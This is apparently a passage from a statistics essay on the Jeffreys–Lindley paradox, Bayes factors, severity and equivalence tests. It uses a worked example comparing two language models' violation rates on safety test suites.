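Lindley's paper examined what happens as the sample grows. It used a uniform prior over an interval but left the interval's width out of the equation. The statistician Maurice Bartlett corrected the error later in 1957 and noticed that if the interval is infinitely wide, the posterior probability of the null is 1, whatever the data are. He called this a "silly answer". Jeffreys had noticed the problem in 1935, when he wrote that without any limit on the range of possible values, no number of observations could establish a difference.

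Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, distinguishes the two effects and calls the second "Bartlett's Anomaly". In one of his illustrations, 100 observations give z = 2.5 and a p-value of 0.012. With the same data and even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null rises as the alternative becomes vaguer, from 0.31 at t = 1 to 0.81 at t = 10 and 0.98 at t = 100. An analyst could therefore "prove" any null hypothesis by choosing a vague enough alternative.

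Lovric mainly criticizes a 1993 paper in which Christian Robert defined the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox as what happens when the prior variance goes to infinity. The criticism is historically correct, since Lindley clearly held the prior fixed and let the sample grow. Lovric's argument is weaker where it treats the lack of any prior width in Lindley's equation as evidence of what Lindley meant, because the width is missing due to a slip that Bartlett corrected.

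Robert later discussed both readings and noted that they are mathematically equivalent. He still thinks the more important lesson concerns very wide priors, which he says should not be used in the ordinary way to test a point null. He also withdrew his 1993 remedy, which adjusted the prior odds to compensate for a wide prior and gave answers close to the p-value. He now calls its construction "flawed" because it depends on the height of the prior density at a single point, a height that can be changed without changing the distribution.

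For someone reading a safety report, the prior scale deserves more attention than the terminology. The number of prompts and the p-value are fixed after the test, but the analyst can still produce very different Bayes factors by changing t. Collecting more data does not remove this dependence, because in a test of a point null, doubling a wide prior's scale doubles the Bayes factor at any sample size. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, remarks that this surprises people who know Bayesian methods mainly from estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate.

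Bartlett suggested letting the prior narrow in proportion to 1/√n, on the grounds that researchers who plan large samples must expect small effects. This keeps nt² constant, so the conflict no longer grows with n. But it also limits the evidence for the null no matter how large n gets, which Wagenmakers and Ly regard as a fatal objection. They add that researchers often collect large samples simply because data are easy to get. This certainly happens with language models.

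### The two-model example under different priors

Many Bayesian analysts use t = 1 as a default and call it a unit-information prior, because it carries about as much information as one observation. In the two-model example, one observation is the difference in score between a response from the new model and one from the old model, where a violation scores 1 and any other response scores 0. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so under the default prior, the models' violation rates would typically differ by around 20 percentage points.

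With z = 2.35 and 100,000 responses per model, the Bayes factor is about 20 in favour of equal rates. With even prior odds, the posterior probability that the rates are equal is 0.95.

But the default prior is a poor one for rare harms. The old model's violation rate is about 2%, so the new model's can be at most about 2 points lower. The prior puts 46% of its probability on larger drops, which would make the violation rate negative. Removing that 46% and rescaling the rest lowers the Bayes factor to about 11. Even then, a tenfold increase in violations would be an ordinary result of retraining under the alternative hypothesis.

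A smaller prior scale gives a very different picture.

| Prior scale (percentage points) | Bayes factor | Posterior of equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 to 1 against equal rates | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 4.1 to 1 against | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 against | 0.34 |
| 1 | Even | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.0 to 1 for equal rates | 0.66 |
| 5 | 4.9 to 1 for | 0.83 |
| 20 (the default, t = 1) | 20 to 1 for | 0.95 |

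With a normal prior centred on zero, the Bayes factor against equal rates is at most about 4.1, whatever the prior's scale. On Kass and Raftery's common scale, which Ormerod and colleagues reproduce, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is not worth more than a bare mention, and one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence. So the p-value of 0.019 is at best modest evidence of a difference.

An analyst could get a larger ratio against the null by dropping the prior and comparing the null with a difference of exactly 0.15 points. The data are about 16 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the null. But 0.15 was picked after seeing the data, and in any data set some value picked that way will fit at least as well as the null. Wagenmakers and Ly make a similar complaint about people who see an unwelcome Bayes factor and then decide that the prior was too wide.

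The scale should therefore come from outside the test, and a developer's own records are probably the best source. If the last dozen upgrades typically changed the violation rate by half a point, then 0.5 is a defensible scale and 20 is not. A developer without such records could report the Bayes factor over a range of scales, as in the table, which would show that it switches from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other at a scale of about one point.

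According to Cousins, the conflict can arise when the spread of values allowed by the null is much smaller than the standard error, which in turn is much smaller than the prior scale of the alternative. In the example, the standard error is 0.064 points. The default prior is more than 300 times as wide as that, while the half-point prior is only about eight times as wide.

The null could also fail the condition. If retraining always moves the violation rate a little, an honest version of "no difference" would allow small changes, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Wagenmakers and Ly call this a peri-null hypothesis. Compared with the half-point alternative, it comes out ahead by about 1.2 to 1, whereas the exact null was behind by 1.9 to 1. The conflict with the p-value survives in a weaker form. For a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor for a peri-null can never exceed the ratio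 of the two prior scales, which is 10 here. (Fixing a margin and testing whether the difference lies inside it is another way out, and needs its own methods.)

### When the difference is real

The paradox holds the p-value fixed as n grows, which doesn't happen with real data. If two models differ, z grows with √n. The exponential term in the Bayes factor then shrinks far faster than the √n factor grows, so the significance test and the Bayesian analysis both eventually reject the null. Robert complains that most commentaries on the paradox overlook this.

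The next table adds Bayes factors to the earlier p-values for observed rates of 2.00% and 2.15%.

| Prompts per model | p | Bayes factor, default prior | Bayes factor, half-point prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 31 to 1 for equal rates | 1.3 to 1 for |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 76 to 1 for | 2.1 to 1 for |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 20 to 1 for | 1.9 to 1 against |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹³ | 1 billion to 1 against | 40 billion to 1 against |

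With the default prior, adding prompts at first moves the Bayes factor in the wrong direction, towards equal rates. It peaks at about 18,000 prompts per model, where it favours equal rates by 82 to 1, and then moves towards a difference. A developer who stopped at the peak could report strong evidence of no difference, even if the true difference was 0.15 points. At that sample size, the significance test would at least have been inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.32.

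The p-value reaches 0.05 at about 69,400 prompts, but the default Bayes factor favors equal rates until about 222,000, so the two methods disagree between those sizes. With the half-point prior, the Bayes factor starts to favor a difference at about 70,000 prompts, almost the same size at which the result becomes significant.

The statistician José Bernardo objected to point-null tests because a Bayes factor will support a false null whenever the true value lies within a few standard errors of it. Defenders of Jeffreys reply that a simple hypothesis can be the best one to use for now without being exactly true, and that more data will reveal a difference that matters. Waiting for more data works well in physics, but it is less useful when a developer has to decide this month whether to release a model.

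### A different Bayesian question

A developer who has no reason to single out a difference of exactly zero can use a continuous prior, which spreads probability smoothly over the possible differences without assigning a positive probability to any single value. The posterior then gives the probability of any range of differences. With a very wide prior, the posterior for the two-model example is centred on 0.15 points with a standard deviation of 0.064, and the probability that the new model is worse is 99.1%. With the half-point prior, that probability is 99.0%.

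The prior scale barely matters here, whereas it changed the Bayes factor from 1.9 to 1 against equal rates to 20 to 1 in favor of them. The p-value doesn't conflict with this result either, because in this setting half the two-sided p-value is approximately the posterior probability that the observed difference has the wrong sign. Jeffreys accepted this use of p-values when the question was not whether the difference was zero.

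A Bayesian can hold both conclusions. With the default prior and even odds, the probabilities in the two-model example are about 95.2% that the rates are equal, 4.8% that the new model is worse and 0.04% that it is better. The rates are probably equal, but if they differ, the new model is almost certainly worse. Wagenmakers and Ly show the same thing with three data sets of 20, 82 and 332 observations. In all three, if there is an effect, the odds are 48 to 1 that it is positive. But as the sample grows, the Bayes factor goes from 2 to 1 for an effect, to even, to 2 to 1 against.

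A report of a Bayesian result is incomplete unless it specifies the question the analysis was designed to answer. The same responses can give a 99% probability that the new model is worse and a 95% probability that the two models are equal. The second figure depends on putting half the prior probability on exact equality.

### How often the methods disagree

Lovric rejects Jeffreys's view that the conflict is very rare. He calculates the number of observations at which a result just significant at level alpha gives the null a posterior probability of 1 − alpha. The figures below use his definition, with t = 1 and even prior odds.

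| Alpha | Posterior of the null | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 16,816 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 116,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 538,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.46 million |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 105 million |

Lovric prints 2,195,961 for the 0.01 level, but the calculation he describes gives about 7.46 million. His other figures are correct to within rounding. The formula printed beside his table is inverted and gives the Bayes factor against the null.

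The definition is strict, and a milder conflict appears with far fewer items. On a suite of 12,000 items, the size of AILuminate's official set, a result with p = 0.05 would leave the null hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.94. Prior odds also matter a great deal. Robert notes that if the null starts out ten times as probable as the alternative, 164 observations are enough for its posterior probability to reach 0.95.

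These thresholds show when a conflict is possible but not how often one happens. Ormerod and colleagues argue that the probability of a conflict becomes vanishingly small in large samples, because the p-value cannot stay fixed as n grows. They are right if there is a real difference and it stays the same size. The argument fails if two models are exactly equal and the developer keeps alpha at 0.05, because the false positive rate then stays at about 5%. With 100,000 items and the default prior, the Bayes factor favours the null unless z exceeds 3.4, so the methods disagree in 4.9% of comparisons between equal models. That share rises towards 5% as the suite grows.

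With the half-point prior and 100,000 prompts for each of the two models, the Bayes factor switches from favoring no difference to favoring a difference at z = 2.05. The Bayes factor and the significance test then disagree only when the p-value is between about 0.04 and 0.05. This happens in about 1% of comparisons between equal models, so Jeffreys's description of "very rare" is fair in this case.

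When the significance test and the Bayes factor disagree, which is right more often depends on how large real differences tend to be. Suppose many pairs of models are compared, with 100,000 prompts per model, and half the pairs are exactly equal. Results with z between 1.96 and 3.4 in either direction are significant, but the default Bayes factor favours equality. If the unequal pairs typically differ by around 20 points, about 93% of these results come from equal pairs, so the Bayes factor is usually right. If they typically differ by around half a point, about 73% of these results come from unequal pairs, so the significance test is usually right.

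## Whether a significant result can support the null

Some statisticians draw a stronger conclusion from the disagreement between p-values and Bayes factors. They argue that a barely significant result from a very large sample is evidence for the null hypothesis. If they are right, a developer whose million-prompt suite shows a rise in violations with p = 0.04 could cite that result as a sign that the upgrade changed nothing. The argument runs as follows:

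1. Evidence is comparative. Data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under it.
2. A barely significant result from a very large sample can be more probable under the null than under the alternative.
3. Such a result therefore supports the null over the alternative.

The logic is sound, but the second premise is true only of some alternatives, and this limits what the conclusion is worth.

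### Evidence as a comparison

Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, illustrate the first premise with a coin that lands heads five times out of five. For a fair coin the one-sided p-value is 0.031, whatever the rival explanation is. If the rival is a two-headed coin, the data are 32 times as probable under the rival as under the fair coin. If the rival is a tosser who always starts with heads up, which raises the chance of heads to about 51.5%, the ratio is only 1.17. If the fifth toss lands tails instead, the p-value is 0.19, which still counts mildly against the fair coin, even though the tails rules out the two-headed coin and so decides that comparison in favor of the fair coin.

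Fisher took the opposite view. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, he held that an accurate p-value already accounts for sample size, so readers should judge the evidence by the p-value alone. On this view, p = 0.05 is equally strong evidence against the null with 50 prompts or 50 million, and no p-value is ever evidence for the null. That is coherent if a p-value only measures how surprising the data are under the null. But a developer deciding whether an upgrade made the model worse is comparing two hypotheses, and a result that is surprising under one may be even more surprising under the other.

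Ormerod and colleagues point out that someone can prefer one of two statistical models without thinking that either fits the data well. Jeffreys shared this concern, and Cousins quotes his advice that when the two methods conflict on a huge sample, the analyst should suspect "internal correlation" and test for it. In a safety suite, the likely cause is near-duplicate prompts, and the staff should look for them before debating which hypothesis the results support.

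### A calculation without a prior

One version of the second premise uses no prior over effects. Suppose a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has 99% power against some stated effect, and the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05.

If the null is true, every p-value is equally likely, so the probability of landing in that range is 1%. For the stated effect, a p-value in the range means a z-score between 1.960 and 2.054 (the matching negative range is practically impossible). Power of 99% means that the effect moves the average z-score to 1.960 + 2.326 = 4.286. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability under the effect is

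$$\Phi(2.054 - 4.286) - \Phi(1.960 - 4.286) = 0.0128 - 0.0100 = 0.0028$$

The result is therefore about 3.6 times as probable under the null as under the effect. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of power. The second column gives the rise in violations that the test would detect with that power in the two-model example, with 100,000 prompts per model.

| Power | Stated rise (points) | Chance of 0.04 < p < 0.05 if the rise is real | More probable under |
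|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 3.7% | The rise, 3.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 2.7% | The rise, 2.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 1.7% | The rise, 1.7 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 1.0% | About even |
| 99% | 0.27 | 0.28% | The null, 3.6 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.32 | 0.04% | The null, 27 to 1 |

These ratios ignore the direction of the difference, which a developer always knows. Half of the 1% probability under the null comes from results in which the new model looks safer. If the new model looks worse, the relevant probability under the null is therefore 0.5%, and the ratio of 3.6 falls to 1.8. The result then favors the null only if the test has more than about 98% power, rather than 95%.

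With the direction known, the comparison has a simple form. If δ is the stated effect in standard errors, the data are

$$\exp\left[\delta\left(\frac{\delta}{2} - z\right)\right]$$

times as probable under the null as under the effect. The null is ahead whenever the observed difference is less than half the stated one. In the two-model example, the observed rise of 0.15 points favours a rise of 0.27 over no rise by about 2.5 to 1, but it favours no rise over a rise of 0.4 points by about 140 to 1.

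Jack Good made the same case to an imaginary student he called Simplissimus. The student names any probability of heads other than 50%, and Good picks a sample large enough for a significant result to fall much closer to 50% than to the student's figure. Wagenmakers and Ly reproduce an example in which the student says 57%. With 8,517 heads in 16,700 tosses, the share of heads is 51% and the p-value is just below 0.01. That result is about 10⁵¹ times as probable with a fair coin as with a 57% coin.

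So the second premise is true for any single alternative named in advance, provided the sample is large enough.

### Some alternative always wins

Good's student has to name a figure before he sees the result. If he could wait, he would say 51% and win. Similarly, in the two-model example, a rise of exactly 0.15 points, picked after the test, is favored over equal rates by 16 to 1. Cousins gives the general ratio as exp(z²/2), which depends only on the z-score. At p = 0.05 it is 6.8 to 1 against the null, whatever the sample size.

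If the p-value stays at 0.05, a larger suite narrows the range of alternatives that fit the data better than the null. In the example, every rise between zero and 0.30 points fits better than zero, and every larger rise fits worse. Whether the result favors the null over the alternative therefore depends on how much weight the alternative gives to values inside that range.

Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage showed how this weighting works in a 1963 passage that Lopes and Polson quote in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018). If the null is true, z falls between 1.96 and 2.58 about 2% of the time. If the alternative is true and makes all values of z between −20 and 20 about equally likely, z falls between 1.96 and 2.58 at most 1.55% of the time. A result in that range therefore mildly supports the null.

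With 100,000 prompts per model, z-scores from −20 to 20 correspond to differences of up to about 1.3 points in either direction. With a million prompts, the same differences would produce z-scores from about −63 to 63. The chance of landing in the interval would then fall to 0.5%, and the same result would favour the null by about 4 to 1. But someone who expects retraining to move the violation rate by only a tenth of a point would not accept either calculation.

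The weighting can push a result only so far against the null. Lopes and Polson consider an alternative that puts half its weight on the observed difference and half on its mirror image. At p = 0.05 this gives a ratio of 0.29, or 3.4 to 1 against the null. They claim that at least 30% of the null hypotheses that a classical test rejects are true, which doesn't follow. With even prior odds, a ratio of 0.29 gives the null a posterior probability of 23%, and that ratio applies only to results at exactly p = 0.05, not to those below it. Aust and colleagues cite a different bound against the null, 1/(−e·p·ln p), which holds for a wide class of priors. It is 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05 and about 5 to 1 in the two-model example.

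There is no matching limit on the evidence for the null, because a vague enough alternative makes any null look well supported. A developer who offers a significant result as support for "no change" should therefore have to specify the size of rise that fits the data less well than "no change" does.

### Severity

The econometrician Aris Spanos and the philosopher Deborah Mayo object to the conclusion for a different reason. They say a significant result from a huge sample does count against the null, but warrants inferring only a small discrepancy from it. Robert, replying to a 2013 paper by Spanos, describes two fallacies that Spanos wants to avoid: treating a rejection as evidence for a particular alternative, and treating a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it. Spanos thinks that people who use p-values are prone to the first fallacy and that people who use Bayes factors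 commit the second.

Their remedy is a further calculation after the test. Take the claim that the true rise is greater than some value θ₁. Its severity is the probability of observing a smaller rise than the one actually found, if the true rise were exactly θ₁:

$$SEV(\theta > \theta_1) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{observed rise} - \theta_1}{SE}\right)$$

The claim that the new model's violation rate rose by more than 0.05 points has a severity of Φ((0.15 − 0.05)/0.064) = Φ(1.57) = 0.94. If the true rise were only 0.05 points, 94% of repeats would show a smaller gap than the developer saw, so the claim has passed a demanding test. The severity falls to 0.78 for a rise above 0.10 points and 0.50 for a rise above 0.15. With a threshold of 0.9, the strongest claim the data support is that the rate rose by at least 0.068 points.

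The next table applies both ideas to a result with p exactly 0.05, using the standard errors from the two-model example. All rises are in percentage points.

| Prompts per model | Observed rise | Rises that fit better than zero | Largest rise warranted at severity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | Up to 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | Up to 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.125 | Up to 0.25 | 0.043 |
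| 1,000,000 | 0.040 | Up to 0.08 | 0.014 |

Severity therefore accounts for the sample size without a prior. The same p-value warrants inferring a rise of almost half a point on the smallest suite and about a hundredth of a point on the largest. But severity is less novel than it looks. The value at severity 0.9 is the lower end of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, so a report that prints the interval already gives readers this number.

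Robert objects that the user must choose a severity threshold, which is as arbitrary as a significance level, and must also decide which discrepancy is large enough to matter. He thinks the second choice brings in a judgement about losses, which Spanos wants to keep out of testing. He also objects that the method turns a two-sided question into a one-sided one after the user has seen the data. And he rejects Spanos's point that other values fit the data better than the null does. The best-fitting value varies from sample to sample and almost never equals the true value exactly, so some other value would fit better even if the null were true.

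That last reply is correct, and it also weakens the 16-to-1 objection above. The complaint about losses has less force in safety work, because a developer has to say how large a rise would matter anyway. The Bayes factor also requires such a choice, since someone has to set its prior scale.

Sprenger, whose reply to the paradox Robert also discusses, would ask how much worse predictions become if the null value replaces the estimate, instead of asking whether the null is true. His score averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions, and for normal data and a flat prior it equals (z² + 1)/2n. In the two-model example, the score is about 0.00003 for each new pair of responses, so assuming equal rates barely reduces predictive accuracy.

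Robert notes that the theory sets no threshold for a small enough score. A worse problem is that a developer could use this score to dismiss a doubling of the worst violations in the suite when they are rare. If a harm doubles from one response in 10,000 to two, the loss per response is also only about 0.00004, because nearly all responses are harmless either way.

### Significance levels that shrink as the suite grows

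If p = 0.05 means less in a larger sample, one remedy is to demand a smaller p-value. Lindley wrote in 1957 that 5% in a small sample "does not mean the same as 5% in to-morrow's large one". Jeffreys had suggested in 1938 that a tester could set a stricter limit for significance in large samples, and Egon Pearson, who helped found the theory of error rates, later judged the idea "quite legitimate".

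The case for lowering alpha as the sample grows does not require a Bayesian premise. A tester who keeps alpha at 0.05 uses the extra data only to reduce false negatives, while the false positive rate stays the same. Wagenmakers and Ly contrast this tester with one who minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates. The second tester lowers alpha as the sample grows, so the two will sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same data. With equal weights and a single stated effect, the second tester's cut-off is half that effect, which is also the break-even point in the calculation without a prior.

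Lowering the significance level to a fixed value such as 0.005 does not solve the problem. On 100,000 items with the default prior, a result with p = 0.005 still favours the null by about 6 to 1. Several proposals therefore set the level according to n.

Good's standardised p-value converts a p-value from a sample of size n to its equivalent in a sample of 100 by multiplying it by √(n/100) and capping the result at one half. The p-value of 0.019 in the two-model example reaches the cap, so by this standard it is no evidence against equal rates.

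In 2016 Michael Naaman proposed a significance level that falls as a power of the sample size n, such as n^−1.2. A tester who keeps adding data and retesting at this level will make only a finite number of false positives and false negatives, while keeping alpha at 0.05 would continue to produce false positives. The proposed level is very strict for large samples, at one in a million for 100,000 items.

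Wagenmakers offered a shortcut in 2022 for readers who have only a p-value and a sample size. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* gives the Bayes factor for the null as approximately 3p√n when p is at most 0.10. For p = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the shortcut gives 3 × 0.05 × 316 = 47, and the full formula gives 46. For the two-model example, the shortcut gives 18 and the full formula gives 20.

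Aust and colleagues found that, in 704 published t-tests, the approximation behind the rule was off by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. They say the rule also requires a roughly normal estimate, a prior that is wide compared with the standard error, and a p-value that isn't corrected for multiple tests. The n in the rule is the effective sample size, so if 100,000 overlapping prompts carry only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, a p-value of 0.05 gives 15 instead of 47. The documentation for *p to bf*, an R function that applies the rule, warns that it rests on many assumptions and might not be reliable.

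The rule's biggest weakness for safety suites is its default prior, which is far too wide for rare harms. Aust and colleagues show how to switch priors by dividing the Bayes factor by the ratio of the two prior densities at the observed value. With a prior scale of half a point, the divisor in the two-model example is about 39, so a Bayes factor of 20 to 1 for equal rates becomes 1.9 to 1 against them. The blog post suggests that readers who doubt the prior instead report a band, from the default Bayes factor to the one most strongly against the null under any normal prior centred on it. In this example, the band runs from 20 to 1 for equal rates to 4.1 to 1 against them, which is so wide that it mainly shows how little can be concluded from the p-value.

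*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials. Of the 30,790 results with p-values of 0.05 or less, 4,088 had a Bayes factor that favoured the null on a default prior, 487 of them by more than 3 to 1. In one trial of a training programme for primary-care staff, the effect on patients' blood sugar had a p-value of 0.01 and a Bayes factor of 3 to 1 in favour of no effect.

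Velidi and colleagues go further and call the 4,088 results candidate false positives, because the share of such results rises in step with alpha. But most of them are unlikely to be false positives unless selective reporting has inflated the error rate. About 43% of all the results were significant. Even if every test of a real effect had been significant, at most 60% of the tests could have had a true null, and a 5% error rate among those would produce about 2,100 false positives. So real effects, presumably small ones, should account for close to half of the flagged results or more.

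Psychologists Maximilian Maier and Daniël Lakens argue that researchers should justify their choice of alpha for each study. One of their approaches weighs the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative. The other lowers alpha as the sample size grows, so that a significant result always favours the alternative. This second approach still requires a prior scale, and the next table shows how much the scale affects the chance of detecting a true rise in violations from 2% with 100,000 prompts per model.

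| Rule | Significance level | Chance of detecting a rise of 0.15 points | Chance of detecting a rise of 0.30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 0.05 | 65% | 99.6% |
| Bayes factor of 1, half-point prior | 0.04 | 62% | 99.5% |
| Good's standardised p-value of 0.05 | 0.0016 | 21% | 93% |
| Bayes factor of 1, default prior | 0.0007 | 15% | 89% |
| Naaman's level, n^−1.2 | 0.000001 | 0.6% | 39% |

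A stricter significance level makes a test for harm more likely to miss real deterioration. A developer who adopted the default-prior rule would miss a rise of 0.15 points in 85% of tests instead of 35%. Reaching 80% power would take about 350,000 prompts per model, compared with 142,000 at the fixed level.

Whether to tighten alpha should therefore depend on which claim a rejection supports. When a developer claims that a new defence makes a model safer, a rejection supports that claim, and a stricter level on a huge suite guards against overstating a trivial gain. But when the test is meant to warn that an upgrade has made a model worse, a stricter level suppresses warnings. Robert adds that no theory determines how fast alpha should fall as the sample grows. He points out that Spanos recommends a level of 0.003 for an example in which the p-value is 0.0027, close enough to suggest that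 the level was chosen to fit the data. A developer could as easily choose a level slightly below the observed p-value to avoid a rejection, so the rule for setting alpha has to be written down before the test.

### No difference, or none that matters

Some of the arguments above support the claim that the rates are exactly equal, and others support the separate claim that the rates do not differ enough to matter.

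Only the Bayes factor for a point null can support exact equality, and it can do so because the prior puts a lump of probability there. The data cannot single out zero from nearby values. In the two-model example, the data are twice as probable under a rise of 0.02 points as under no rise, and nobody would care about a rise that small. Jeffreys defended the lump by arguing that the burden of proof lies with the more complicated hypothesis. His example was a breeding experiment that produces 459 plants of one type and 137 of another, where Mendel's theory predicts a ratio of 3 to 1. A geneticist would go on predicting 3 to 1 rather than 459 to 137, which is sensible because a theory specified the ratio in advance. No theory predicts that retraining a language model leaves its violation rate exactly unchanged, so a developer has much less reason to give exact equality extra prior probability.

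The calculation without a prior supports a different claim, that the rise is probably smaller than the stated size. It favors zero over a rise of that size, but it favors a small rise over the stated one at least as strongly. If the stated size is the smallest that would matter, this comes close to "none that matters". Severity can also support this kind of claim if the developer uses it to assess whether the rise is below a given size. In the two-model example, the claim that the rise is less than 0.25 points has a severity of 0.94. Severity is usually used after a rejection to say that the rise is at least a certain size, which supports neither kind of "no difference". A stricter significance level does not support either kind, because it changes how often the developer raises an alarm but adds no evidence that the models are alike.

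A significant result from a very large suite can therefore be good news. Suppose the developer tests each model on a million prompts and finds a rise of 0.04 points, with p = 0.049. The 95% interval runs from just above zero to 0.08 points. The new model is probably a little worse, but the result is several trillion times as probable under equal rates as under a rise of 0.2 points. If 0.2 is the smallest rise that matters, this is excellent evidence that the upgrade did no meaningful harm. The evidence is this strong only if the developer chose 0.2 before seeing the data.

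## Showing that a difference is too small to matter

To show that an upgrade did no meaningful harm, a developer reverses the usual test. The developer sets a margin, the smallest rise in violations that would matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that violations rose by at least that much. A small suite or too few repeats now makes it harder for the developer to reject that hypothesis.

### Reversing the burden of proof

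European pesticide regulation recently changed in this way. Companies used to compare bee colonies at treated and untreated fields, and regulators often read a non-significant difference as evidence that a pesticide was safe. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026) report in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* that none of 63 field and semi-field studies of neonicotinoid insecticides had enough power to detect a 7% fall in colony size, the limit in the 2013 European guidance. Fewer than 27% could have detected a fall of more than 35%.

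In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reversed the test. A pesticide now counts as low risk only if the field study rejects the hypothesis that it shrinks bee colonies by 10% or more. EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* assumes that the product does harm, because companies run field studies only when earlier tests have failed to rule out a risk.

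A similar starting assumption is reasonable for a retrained language model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower data set) can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is entirely harmless.

Researchers who assess genetically modified crops sometimes call the difference test a "proof of hazard" and the equivalence test a "proof of safety". Both names overstate what the tests show. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* calls the first one misleading, since many differences between crops pose no danger to health, and adds that a statistical result should never automatically settle whether a food is safe. The second name is useful mainly because it implies who is responsible for providing the evidence. According to *The use of statistical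 tools in field testing of putative effects*, an equivalence test obliges the people who claim safety to run well-replicated experiments with enough power.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* traces it to Schuirmann and several other statisticians. With d for the observed difference, SE for its standard error and m for the margin, it works as follows:

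1. Declare m and the significance level before seeing any data.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model's violation rate is higher by m or more, using z = (m − d)/SE.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is lower by m or more, using z = (d + m)/SE.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject. At the 0.05 level, both z-scores must be at least 1.645.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. The true difference can't be both above the upper margin and below the lower one, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true. To make a false claim, the developer would have to wrongly reject that hypothesis, which has a probability of at most 5%.

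A non-inferiority test leaves out step 3. It suits a new model that has other advantages, such as simplicity, interpretability or lower cost (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). It also suits most upgrades, because few developers would object to fewer violations. The full equivalence test suits changes that should not affect behaviour, such as faster serving software. It can also catch a model that has fewer violations because it refuses more requests of every kind.

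TOST passes at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and m, so you can check the interval instead of doing the two tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

In the two-model example, the observed rise is 0.15 percentage points with a standard error of 0.064, so the 90% interval runs from 0.045 to 0.255 points. The lower test passes easily at every margin in the table, so the result depends on the upper test.

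| Margin (points) | z for the upper test | p | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | No |
| 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.3 | 2.35 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 0.00000002 | Yes |

The difference is statistically significant, and the two models are also equivalent within a margin of 0.5 points. Both results can hold because the new model is probably a little worse, but the rise is almost certainly smaller than half a point. With a margin of 0.2 points, the data are too imprecise to show either that the models are equivalent or that the rise exceeds the margin.

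The result also depends on the significance level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 0.025, which means using the upper end of the 95% interval. That would raise the smallest margin the example could pass from 0.255 to 0.275 points. EFSA chose a more lenient level of 0.2, which accepts a one-in-five chance of passing a pesticide whose true effect is exactly at the limit. Even at that level, the example narrowly fails with a margin of 0.2 points.

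### How many items a claim of equivalence takes

For a non-inferiority test on independent samples, the number of items per model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(m - \theta)^2}$$

where θ is the true rise, z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided level of 0.05 and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. An equivalence test needs more items because two tests have to reject. If the true difference is zero, each of them may fail only 10% of the time, so 1.28 replaces 0.84.

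The table assumes a 2% violation rate in the old model and 80% power.

| Margin (points) | Non-inferiority, no true difference | Equivalence, no true difference | Non-inferiority, true rise of half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,700 | 13,400 | 41,000 |
| 0.2 | 61,000 | 84,000 | 248,000 |
| 0.1 | 242,000 | 336,000 | 981,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A true rise of half the margin also roughly quadruples it, compared with no true difference. Retraining usually changes the rate a little, so a developer who assumes no true difference when planning will often have too few items to show that any rise is smaller than the margin.

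Giving both models the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. The variance then depends on p_d, the share of prompts on which the models' verdicts differ. If the true difference is zero, p_d replaces the expression in square brackets. If the verdicts differ on 1.5% of prompts, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points takes about 3,700 prompts instead of 9,700.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this share for compressed models, whose developers store the weights at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. He collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test items. At the median, 12% of items changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy changed by 2.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of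 those they still differed on individual items.

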